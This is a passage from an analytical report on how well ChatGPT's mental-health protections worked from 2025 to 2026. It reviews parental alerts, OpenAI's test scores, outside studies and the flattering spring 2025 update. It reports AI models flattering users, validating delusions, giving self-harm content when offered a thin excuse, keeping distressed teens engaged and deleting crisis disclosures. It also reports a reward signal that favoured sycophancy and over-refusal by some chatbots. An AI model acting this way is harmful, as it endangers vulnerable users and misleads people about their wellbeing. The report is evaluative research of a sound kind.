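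After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource. That account also triggered two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Both arrived within an hour of the testing on those subjects. Neither alert included the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no more alerts although the testers kept writing about the same dangers.

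Two alerts for 541 crisis-level prompts may be reasonable, since many prompts can come from one emergency and a parent doesn't need an email about each. The test account also ran through 13 different conditions in a few weeks, so it did not look much like a real child's, and a human reviewer may have noticed. Even so, the three-day delay was far longer than OpenAI's target of an hour. Common Sense Media found that some mental health apps made for teenagers had a person on the phone with a parent within 15 minutes, though those apps serve far fewer people.

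Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend on weeks of worrying messages, not on how serious any one conversation is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework would not trigger an alert the first time they mentioned suicide. But the activation delay would produce much the same pattern, with no alerts from new accounts and a few from old ones. Four alerts in total are too few to decide between the two explanations.

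This evidence makes it hard to believe that the alerts had worked reliably all along. It doesn't directly measure how well they worked in January 2026, because OpenAI could have changed the detection software or the review team by then.

ABC News noted that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates. The funding doesn't seem to have made the group less critical of OpenAI.

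### Later tests of age prediction and quiet hours

Common Sense Media also tested age prediction, eight months after OpenAI announced it. Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. Some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

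A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on an account's age and how it is used over time, and few real teenagers send 1,000 messages a week. That is a fair excuse for missing the hints about summer camp, but a poor one when a user has typed that they are 13 and the model has registered this. The model can recognize a user's age in conversation while the software that decides which protections apply does not. The same gap appears in the Raine complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age.

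Quiet hours worked better. The testers could not open a chat during the set times until they changed the time zone on the teenager's device. Quiet hours existed in January, and this loophole probably did too, since OpenAI could fix it by using the parent's clock.

### What changed with ChatGPT for Teens

The rest of the October 2026 assessment has more information about the later product. The testers ran 390 mental health prompts on linked accounts of 13-year-olds before and after the August launch. The table covers the 201 prompts that psychiatrists had decided beforehand called for a crisis resource.

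| What the reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77 to 74 percent amounts to about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The share of replies that included a hotline fell more, from 63 to 3 percent for depression and from 88 to 77 percent for suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most. ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, which may be more useful to a 13-year-old than a phone number.

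Common Sense Media acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen mode isn't necessarily to blame. The pre-launch figures come from July and August 2026 and are therefore only indirect evidence about January.

ChatGPT also offered crisis resources too readily. It gave one in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although the experts thought none of the prompts needed one. Teenagers who see a hotline number whenever they mention trouble concentrating may stop reading it.

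The new mode did not "directly facilitate" suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in the tests. It generally withheld methods and refused sexual role play, and the clinical reviewers found much of its advice sound. This is a considerable improvement on the conduct alleged in the Raine case. ChatGPT's most common failing was not getting another person involved.

In one conversation, a tester playing a 13-year-old described three days without sleep, voices and secret messages, then said it had all been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT still recommended talking to an adult, but it discarded the information a later conversation would most need, replying, "Okay, I've removed those disclosures from memory."

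ChatGPT's tone had changed little either. The testers sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most answers after the launch were nearly the same as before. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested telling an adult when the danger came from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did when the worry was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

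## How well did the protections work in tests?

In tests, GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in January 2026, handled open signs of a crisis far better than GPT-4o did. There is less evidence on how it handled distress that came out gradually, but OpenAI's models from just before and after January often handled such distress badly.

### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each new model. The main measure in these reports is not_unsafe, the share of test answers that another language model judges to be within OpenAI's policy on a subject. A score of 0.9 means that the grader found a violation in one answer out of ten.

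OpenAI deliberately makes the test conversations difficult by building them around cases in which its existing models gave poor answers. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as typically very long, with bad replies from older models already in the transcript. The model being tested has to depart from those replies even though they appear to be its own.

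A score of 0.27 means that the model failed 73 percent of a set of cases that OpenAI had picked because models tended to fail them, not that it failed 73 percent of users with delusions. The scores can be used to compare models, but not to estimate how often ordinary users get a dangerous answer.

The table shows the scores from three reports, published in October, November and December 2025. "Mental health" covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. In the first two reports, OpenAI gave separate self-harm scores for conversations about intent and requests for instructions, which the table lists in that order. In December it gave a single score.

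| Model | Report | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | October | 0.273 | 0.507 | 0.874 / 0.805 |
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | November | 0.251 | 0.688 | 0.893 / 0.858 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | October | 0.926 | 0.976 | 0.933 / 0.890 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | November | 0.944 | 0.986 | 0.893 / 0.943 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | November | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.909 / 0.950 |
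| GPT-5.1 Instant | December | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.925 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December | 0.995 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | November | 0.466 | 0.812 | 0.959 / 0.979 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | November | 0.684 | 0.785 | 0.958 / 0.950 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December | 0.684 | 0.785 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December | 0.915 | 0.955 | 0.963 |

The mental health scores changed the most. Instant's score rose from about 0.27 in August to 0.93 in October, when OpenAI released the version it had retrained with clinicians. It fell to 0.88 with GPT-5.1 in November, then reached 0.995 with GPT-5.2 in December, six weeks before Altman's post.

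The dip in November was larger than it looks. In that month's report, the failure rate on hard mental health cases about doubled, from 5.6 percent for the October version to 11.7 percent for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI made GPT-5.1 Instant the default anyway, so users had the lower-scoring model for about a month.

The Thinking models started with much lower scores. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending distressed users to a reasoning model because it considered such models safer. GPT-5 Thinking failed more than half of the mental health cases in these tests. It did better than the August version of Instant, but far worse than the retrained Instant model that replaced it for these users in October.

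Instant's score for emotional reliance peaked at 0.986 in October, then fell to 0.945 with GPT-5.1 and 0.938 with GPT-5.2. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.2 models "especially improve" in all three of these areas, but only the Thinking model improved on emotional reliance.

The self-harm scores are harder to interpret because they differ between reports. In October, OpenAI reported that the update had raised the score for suicidal intent from 0.874 to 0.933. When it tested the same two versions again for the November report, both scored 0.893. In December, it reported a combined score of 0.937 for GPT-5.1 Thinking, which is lower than both of the model's November scores. That couldn't happen if OpenAI had simply averaged the same two tests.

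OpenAI had warned that its new tests might evolve and that values for older models come from their latest versions. That is a fair explanation, but it makes differences of a few points between reports very weak evidence of change. The rise in the mental health score is large enough to be meaningful anyway, but any improvement in the self-harm score between October and January is too small to rely on.

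A near-perfect score also has limits. OpenAI built the mental health test around failures of its earlier models, then trained newer models to avoid them. GPT-5.2 Instant may therefore handle the kinds of delusional conversation OpenAI had thought of better than it handles others. And a reply can stay within the policy while doing little to help. In its October announcement, OpenAI appears to report the same results but describes them as the share of answers "compliant with our desired behaviors", which sounds like a higher standard than not breaking a rule.

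GPT-5.2 Instant was also easier to trick than its predecessor. OpenAI tests for this by adding jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a refusal, to requests that a model should turn down. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878, down from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant. According to OpenAI, some of the errors were grading mistakes, and the rest seemed to involve requests for help with illicit activities. The lower score is therefore weak evidence about how the model responds to suicidal users.

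For GPT-5.1, OpenAI also published early measurements from real use, based on giving the new models to a small group of users and comparing the replies with those of the old models. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on the hard test but better in real conversations, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the improvement in real conversations. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on the hard test and perhaps slightly better in real use. A small change in a test score may therefore be in the opposite direction from the change users experience. OpenAI did not publish live measurements for these categories with GPT-5.2's scores.

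### How many fewer bad answers?

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement included two other kinds of result for the retrained GPT-5 Instant. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared its answers with GPT-4o's on difficult conversations. OpenAI also compared it with the August version of GPT-5, estimating how much less often ChatGPT's answers in real use failed to comply fully with OpenAI's guidelines.

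| Subject | Answers clinicians reviewed | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Fewer poor answers in real use than August's GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | About 80% |

These are all relative reductions, and OpenAI did not say how many bad answers there were to begin with. A 52 percent reduction could therefore describe an alarming model or a fairly good one. If clinicians had objected to half of GPT-4o's answers about suicide, they would still have objected to 24 percent of the new model's, but if they had objected to a tenth, the new figure would be about 5 percent.

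The same problem affects the estimate for real use. On the rough total used above, ChatGPT received about 10 million messages a week with some indication of suicidal thoughts or intent. A 65 percent reduction would leave 35,000 poor replies a week if 1 percent had been poor originally, and 350,000 if 10 percent had been. OpenAI must have had an estimate of the original rate to calculate the reduction, so it could have published that estimate. It also didn't separate minor faults from dangerous ones. A reply that left out a crisis line and one that encouraged suicide might both count as poor.

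The clinicians seem to have found less improvement than OpenAI's automated grader did. They found only 39 percent fewer undesired answers from the October version than from GPT-4o. On the hard mental health test, the grader found violations in 73 percent of answers from the August version and about 7 percent from the October version, a reduction of 90 percent. The improvement over GPT-4o should have been even larger, because OpenAI said the August version had already reduced poor answers in mental health emergencies by more than 25 percent compared with GPT-4o.

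The two groups of conversations may have differed, and the clinicians may have objected to answers that broke no rule. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If many of their disagreements were a matter of taste, some would have objected even to very good answers, making the improvement look smaller than it was. The true figure for the October update is probably between 39 and 90 percent.

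### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. In October, it wrote that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of long conversations, which it had based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. It illustrated the claim with results for users who asked for self-harm instructions.

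OpenAI did not define reliability. The 95 percent figure is a good result on a hard test if it is the share of conversations with no failures, but a much worse one if it is the share of individual replies that were safe. In the second case, someone who asked for dangerous information 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe reply, assuming the errors were independent.

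Results OpenAI published on 14 May 2026 suggest that a serious weakness remained. OpenAI released them when it announced safety summaries, which are notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next, and new training to help the model recognize danger that emerges over time. OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended safe reply when earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request.

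OpenAI reported that performance in long single conversations had improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, by then the default model, improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others.

OpenAI again left out the starting scores, but their maximum values can be calculated because no model can give safe replies more than 100 percent of the time. If the score for suicide and self-harm in long conversations rose by half, it was at most 67 percent before. If OpenAI meant a rise of 50 percentage points, it was at most 50 percent. The equivalent maximum across separate conversations is 72 percent.

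In spring 2026, before these changes, OpenAI's models failed at least a third of the company's hard test cases of gradually emerging suicide risk. GPT-5.2 Instant, an older model, is unlikely to have done much better in January. This does not contradict the 95 percent claim, because the tests differed. Refusing an explicit request for self-harm instructions after a hundred messages is easier than detecting that an innocent-looking question is dangerous because of something the user wrote an hour earlier.

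The safety summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without them, which suggests that the feature barely lowered quality for other users.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have found similar effects of length in real chats. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, for instance by feeding delusions. They gave newer models 589 excerpts from these conversations and had them write a new reply at each point where the original chatbot had replied. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent.

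Moore and colleagues found that conversation length affected a model's replies even after they allowed for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behavior. They checked this because the model could have been copying the chatbot in the transcript, which was usually GPT-4o. Every 100 additional messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies suggesting a personal relationship by about 6.

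### Outside tests of the models in use that winter

The most relevant outside study of delusions, *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.2 and other models with a simulated user who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. 404 Media reported that the models were tested on the user's first message, after 50 exchanges, and with the full history of 116 exchanges. GPT-4o, Grok and Google's Gemini had the worst results, while GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were safer. A clinical paper, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, cites recent simulation studies as finding that GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas.

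This result, from a long conversation, supports OpenAI's high mental health score for the same model. But the test was small. According to the summary by Moore and colleagues, Nicholls's group graded 200 replies by hand, all based on a single simulated conversation. A model that responds well to one delusion about computer simulations may do worse with a user who thinks his mother is poisoning him.

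GPT-5.2 looked much worse in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), by Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues. They gave several models prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, and counted the answers with potentially harmful content. They then repeated the prompts with the excuse "This is for a presentation."

| Prompts | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
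|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Suicide and self-harm, with the excuse | 13% | 54% | 23% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Eating disorders, with the excuse | 34% | 83% | 52% |
| Substance abuse | 31% | 54% | 45% |
| Substance abuse, with the excuse | 45% | 69% | 43% |

By this measure, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 but worse than GPT-5 on every set of prompts except one. OpenAI's scores did not show this, perhaps because its policy allows some general information that the campaign group would count as harmful.

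Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Ash gave harmful answers to 0.4 percent of the original self-harm prompts, a far lower rate than any OpenAI model in the comparison. The authors' ties to Slingshot are a good reason to be careful when comparing Ash with ChatGPT. They are less of a reason to doubt the ranking of OpenAI's own models, because Slingshot has no obvious interest in how those models compare with each other.

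The study also shows how much the results depend on the requests tested. When Stamatis and colleagues tested unmistakably dangerous requests, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 responded appropriately nearly 100 percent of the time. They did equally well when a user tried over several messages to trick them into describing methods of self-harm or suicide. The high rates of harmful content came from less clear-cut requests.

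In another test, the researchers asked 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. GPT-5.2 directly answered every question in the lowest-risk category and almost none in the highest, as one would want, but it also answered 56 percent of those in the second-highest. Ash answered none of the questions in that second-highest category, but it refused nearly all the lowest-risk ones too. Unlike most tests, this one shows when a chatbot gets an excellent safety score by being unhelpful.

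All these tests used OpenAI's API, which software developers use to access its models. ChatGPT has additional safeguards, such as software that blocks some answers, so its users may have seen fewer harmful answers.

A longer test included GPT-5.1 while it was in use. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, one per day, in November and December 2025. The messages came from an imaginary user who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He slowly became psychotic, and eventually he came to suspect the AI too. Four psychology students rated each reply.

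| Model | Day it first raised a mental health problem | Day it began to do so consistently | Days it advised a break from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 25 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 24 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 10 | 23 |

GPT-5.1 Instant first identified the problem two weeks earlier than GPT-4o, but took another two weeks to do so consistently. It never suggested that the user spend less time with it, even after it began consistently recommending professional help. Sterna and colleagues call this pattern recognition without safeguarding. The model presented itself as the user's helper and stayed in the conversation.

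Continuing the conversation is probably a failure if the user's delusion includes the chatbot, because it gives the delusion new material. But advising a lonely person in distress to stop chatting could remove the only contact they have. The researchers also criticized Claude Haiku 4.5 for telling the user to stop prematurely, on day 3, when he had described only mild oddities. Each model went through the script only once, so a second run might have produced somewhat different dates.

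The largest test on single messages is *Between Help and Harm* (2025), by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues. They took 2,046 messages from public collections of mental health conversations and gave each one to five models, three times per model. About 60 percent of the messages showed no crisis, and the rest ranged from panic attacks to suicidal thoughts.

GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, gave harmful answers to 0.35 percent of messages with suicidal thoughts and 1.2 percent of those about self-harm. The rates were 1.1 and 2.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini, a small version of GPT-4o, and 6.4 and 17.5 percent for Grok 4 Fast, a model from Musk's company. Neither OpenAI model was ChatGPT's default in January, so these exact rates don't apply to it. But they suggest that by late 2025 even OpenAI's cheapest models rarely gave a harmful answer to an explicit message about suicide.

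### Earlier and later models

Studies of older models help show how much had changed. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used one AI model to play vulnerable users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another to rate how concerning the replies were on a scale from 1 to 10. The simulated users tried to provoke bad replies. GPT-5, from August 2025, had the second-safest average, at 3.0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best and Grok 4 worst. Scores generally got worse as conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had symptoms of mania or psychosis.

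When Moore and colleagues replayed the conversations, GPT-4o gave delusional replies in about 50 percent of cases. GPT-5.4, which is newer than the model ChatGPT used in January, did so in 16 percent. The share of replies that helped with harm fell from 7 percent to under 1 percent. When a user mentioned harm, GPT-5.4 discouraged it in 63 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for the chatbots in the original conversations, but it still failed to do so in more than a third.

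GPT-5.5, from 2026, did very well in one recent study and very badly in another. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated users with delusions who became more distressed over 16 exchanges and were talking about harming themselves or others by the end. GPT-5.5 endorsed a delusion in fewer than 5 percent of its replies and never enabled harm. Three of the five other models supported delusions in more than half of their replies.

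*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) used much less obvious signs. Its simulated users asked for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and dropped five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse along the way. No single hint amounted to a crisis, but together they were worrying. Three mental health support workers decided what a good reply would be in each case, from gently suggesting support to putting the everyday task aside.

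GPT-5.5 and three models from other companies met the support workers' standard in 26 to 59 percent of conversations when all five hints came in one message, but in only 3 to 6 percent when the hints were spread over 21 messages. Two Claude models met it in 59 to 87 percent of conversations with the spread-out hints, so the task was difficult but possible with the technology of late 2026.

The two studies differ in how openly the user speaks. A model can be very good at rejecting a delusion that a user announces and still miss the warning signs when a user mentions in passing that they haven't slept, eaten or gone to class. The second kind of user may be much more common.

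Neither study tested GPT-5.2, but an earlier model showed signs of the same weakness. Peart and colleagues cite a test by Wei and others in which users gave culturally specific hints of suicidal intent over 15 exchanges. GPT-4o mentioned the risk in 8 percent of its replies and GPT-5 in 42 percent. Since GPT-5 missed most of these hints and GPT-5.5 missed nearly all of a subtler kind, GPT-5.2 was probably unreliable at recognizing such hints in January.

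Professionals miss such signs too. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88 percent of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last appointment. This is a reason not to expect perfection from a chatbot, but it does not explain why one company's models did so much better than another's.

### Who writes the tests and who grades them

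OpenAI has a big advantage as a tester because it can see how people use ChatGPT and measure the whole product, including the safeguards around the model. But it also writes the policy, chooses the test conversations, trains the model, supplies the grader and decides which results to publish. The system cards do not include the test conversations, so nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the tests.

Outside researchers usually publish their methods and have no product to defend, with exceptions such as Slingshot. But their tests are less realistic, since most use invented users and run through the API, and many also use language models as graders. OpenAI's tests and the outside tests both show that newer OpenAI models are much less likely than GPT-4o to support delusions, so that conclusion is fairly safe. Their results differ most on skills that OpenAI's published scores don't measure clearly,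 such as noticing scattered hints.

Automated grading is a smaller problem than it may seem. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) compared AI graders with people on 64 replies to users with psychosis, including some from GPT-4o. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best AI grader scored 0.75 against the two human raters' agreed verdicts. The raters had scored 0.80 with each other before discussing their differences.

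People agree well when the question is specific. Reese's raters answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validated a delusion. Sterna and colleagues found poor agreement on whether a model had told the user to disengage. After they defined exactly what that meant, two raters agreed 95 percent of the time. By contrast, when 27 clinicians in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues rated how "concerning" replies were, the correlation between two people rating the same reply was only 0.41. Peart and colleagues mention a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from GPT-5 and other models and agreed poorly, because some put safety first and others engagement or cultural context. Experts can tell whether a chatbot agreed with a delusion, but they agree much less on how warm, firm or cautious the reply should be.

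Researchers build opposite views of a good reply into their tests. Reese and colleagues mark a reply down if it challenges a delusion, labels it as a symptom or gives practical advice, because any of these could make matters worse. Sterna's group gave higher ratings to models that recognized the symptoms as a mental health problem. OpenAI's own sample reply, in which ChatGPT tells a frightened user that no aircraft can steal thoughts and suggests breathing exercises, would break at least two of Reese's rules. The same reply could therefore make a model look safe in one study and unsafe in another.

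It also matters whether researchers test ChatGPT or only the model behind it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested both, using 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. Research assistants pasted the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT and graded each reply for faults such as flattery and support for delusions. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o had three times as many faults per reply as GPT-5, after adjusting for severity.

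GPT-4o looked nearly twice as bad through the API as in the chat window, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat window, but the difference was smaller. So API tests like those of GPT-5.2 can make ChatGPT look either more or less dangerous than it is.

Kirgis and colleagues also tested one model twice through the API, under the same name and two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed. OpenAI can change a model without announcing it, so even a careful test from December 2025 may not describe exactly what users saw on the day Altman defended ChatGPT.

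## Was OpenAI criticized from both sides?

Critics attacked OpenAI from both sides, sometimes within two weeks of each other. On 18 September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri demanded documents from Altman about the risks ChatGPT posed to children, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025). By 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was responding to subscribers who thought it had become too cautious. But the two groups mostly objected to different features, and OpenAI could have addressed some of each group's complaints without hurting the other.

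### The flattering updates of spring 2025

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the fullest account of how OpenAI loosened and tightened ChatGPT in 2025. For their New York Times investigation, they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died.

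In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few of his staff to look into it. At the time, engineers were preparing the next update to GPT-4o, then the default model, and A/B testing several versions on small groups of users. A version called HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

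Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH, a version of the chatbot, praised users extravagantly and did too much to prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what probably made the model flatter users. In one stage of training, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate answers higher for agreeing with them, so the new signal favored flattery. It also weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI thought changes to how the model used memory and newer data might have contributed too.

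OpenAI and the Times disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, although some testers felt the model was slightly off. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody put the word in a formal test report. OpenAI admitted that putting the ratings ahead of its testers' doubts was "the wrong call".

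OpenAI also had no sycophancy test that could have stopped the release, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, later wrote that such a test costs less than $10 in computing power. DT Next also published his New York Times essay, under the title *Moral hazard*.

Users quickly began mocking HH. When one of them asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, HH replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and went back to GG, a version from late March whose answers it described as "more balanced". But Fortune reported that Altman had written that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were "too sycophant-y and annoying". GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's improvements in math,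 science and coding.

GG probably did more harm than HH, if only because people used it for much longer. Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, and GG was the default for roughly the last two weeks of his life. Of the deaths that were public by January 2026, only Alex Taylor's happened during the few days HH was in use. Most of the others happened in the summer, after OpenAI had gone back to GG, which Altman himself considered too flattering.

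Nearly all the public complaints that spring were about too much flattery. The pressure for more flattery came from OpenAI's own measurements of what users rated highly and returned to.

### Too cold, then too cautious

On 7 August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Users protested immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Another user said the changes had made them more depressed and that they were relapsing with an eating disorder, according to Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*.

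*Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that a petition to keep GPT-4o gathered almost 6,000 signatures. That is about one for every 117,000 of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. The petition hardly shows that most users wanted the old model back, though many who did surely never signed it.

Within three days, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o, though only paying users got it. On 11 August, he posted a long explanation on X, making many of the points he later repeated in his reply to Musk. He wrote that a "small percentage" of users could not tell reality from fiction, that ChatGPT should not reinforce fragile users' delusions, and that OpenAI should generally treat "adult users like adults".

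But Altman also wrote that he worried most about subtler cases, in which people think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being". This is a more careful account of the problem than the one he gave in January. If satisfied users can be harmed, OpenAI can't use their ratings or protests to judge whether it has found the right balance.

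In September, OpenAI began routing sensitive messages to models it considered safer. One user, quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and wrote, "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance." BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that many experts and users had welcomed the change, while some accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

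The subscribers objected to both the caution and the secrecy. They had reason to be surprised by the caution, because OpenAI had given "acute distress" as its example of when it would switch models. Turley's later statement covered any "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder pointed out was a much wider category. If OpenAI had switched models only for the about 0.05 percent of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, most subscribers would never have noticed.

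OpenAI could have avoided the secrecy even more easily. In August, Altman had said that ChatGPT would show which model was answering, but in September Turley said only that it would tell users "when asked". A visible label would have met one of the complaints without changing any safety rules. It might have had a small drawback, since a person in distress could take the label as a rejection, or reword a message to get the old model back.

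### The October post

On 14 October 2025, Altman sided with the users who found ChatGPT too restrictive. He wrote on X that OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and acknowledged that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said that OpenAI had since managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and, with new tools, would "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quoted most of the post.

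Altman promised that within weeks ChatGPT would have a personality closer to "what people liked about 4o". It could act like a friend, he wrote, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". In December, OpenAI would also allow "erotica for verified adults".

The claim of success was hard to check when Altman made it, because OpenAI had released its retrained default model only 11 days earlier and did not publish any results for another 13 days. Keegan noted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's serious mental health issues* that Altman was announcing success little more than a month into a 120-day safety plan. In the results, OpenAI estimated that poor answers had fallen by 65 to 80 percent. This supported "mitigate" in the sense of "reduce", but it did not show that the serious problems were over. Three months later, Altman told Musk that protecting vulnerable users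 was "genuinely hard".

The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" inside OpenAI. He told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

That target doesn't prove that Altman relaxed the limits to increase usage. OpenAI could have reached it by attracting new users or making ChatGPT better at writing code. But daily use also rises when existing users come back more often, and HH had done so well in testing partly because they did. Altman's assurance about "usage-maxxing" is hard to take at face value when the head of the product was complaining that the safer version didn't connect with people.

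GPT-5.1 Instant, probably the friendlier version Altman had promised, became the default in November despite its lower score on OpenAI's hard mental health test.

### Reactions to the post

Senator Josh Hawley replied to Altman on X, "You made ChatGPT 'pretty restrictive'? Really." and accused the chatbot of recommending that children harm and kill themselves. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) predicted that Altman's plan would put more pressure on lawmakers to regulate. Two weeks later, Hawley and senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The bill also followed a September hearing at which parents testified, so Altman's post was at most one of its causes.

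Adler's criticism was more specific. He wrote that Altman had given little evidence that the risks were gone, and he asked OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental health, perhaps every quarter. When OpenAI released its estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal intent or psychosis, he objected that it had left out earlier figures for comparison. The objection was fair, because although OpenAI compared the answers of its new and old models, its estimates did not show whether fewer users showed these signs than before.

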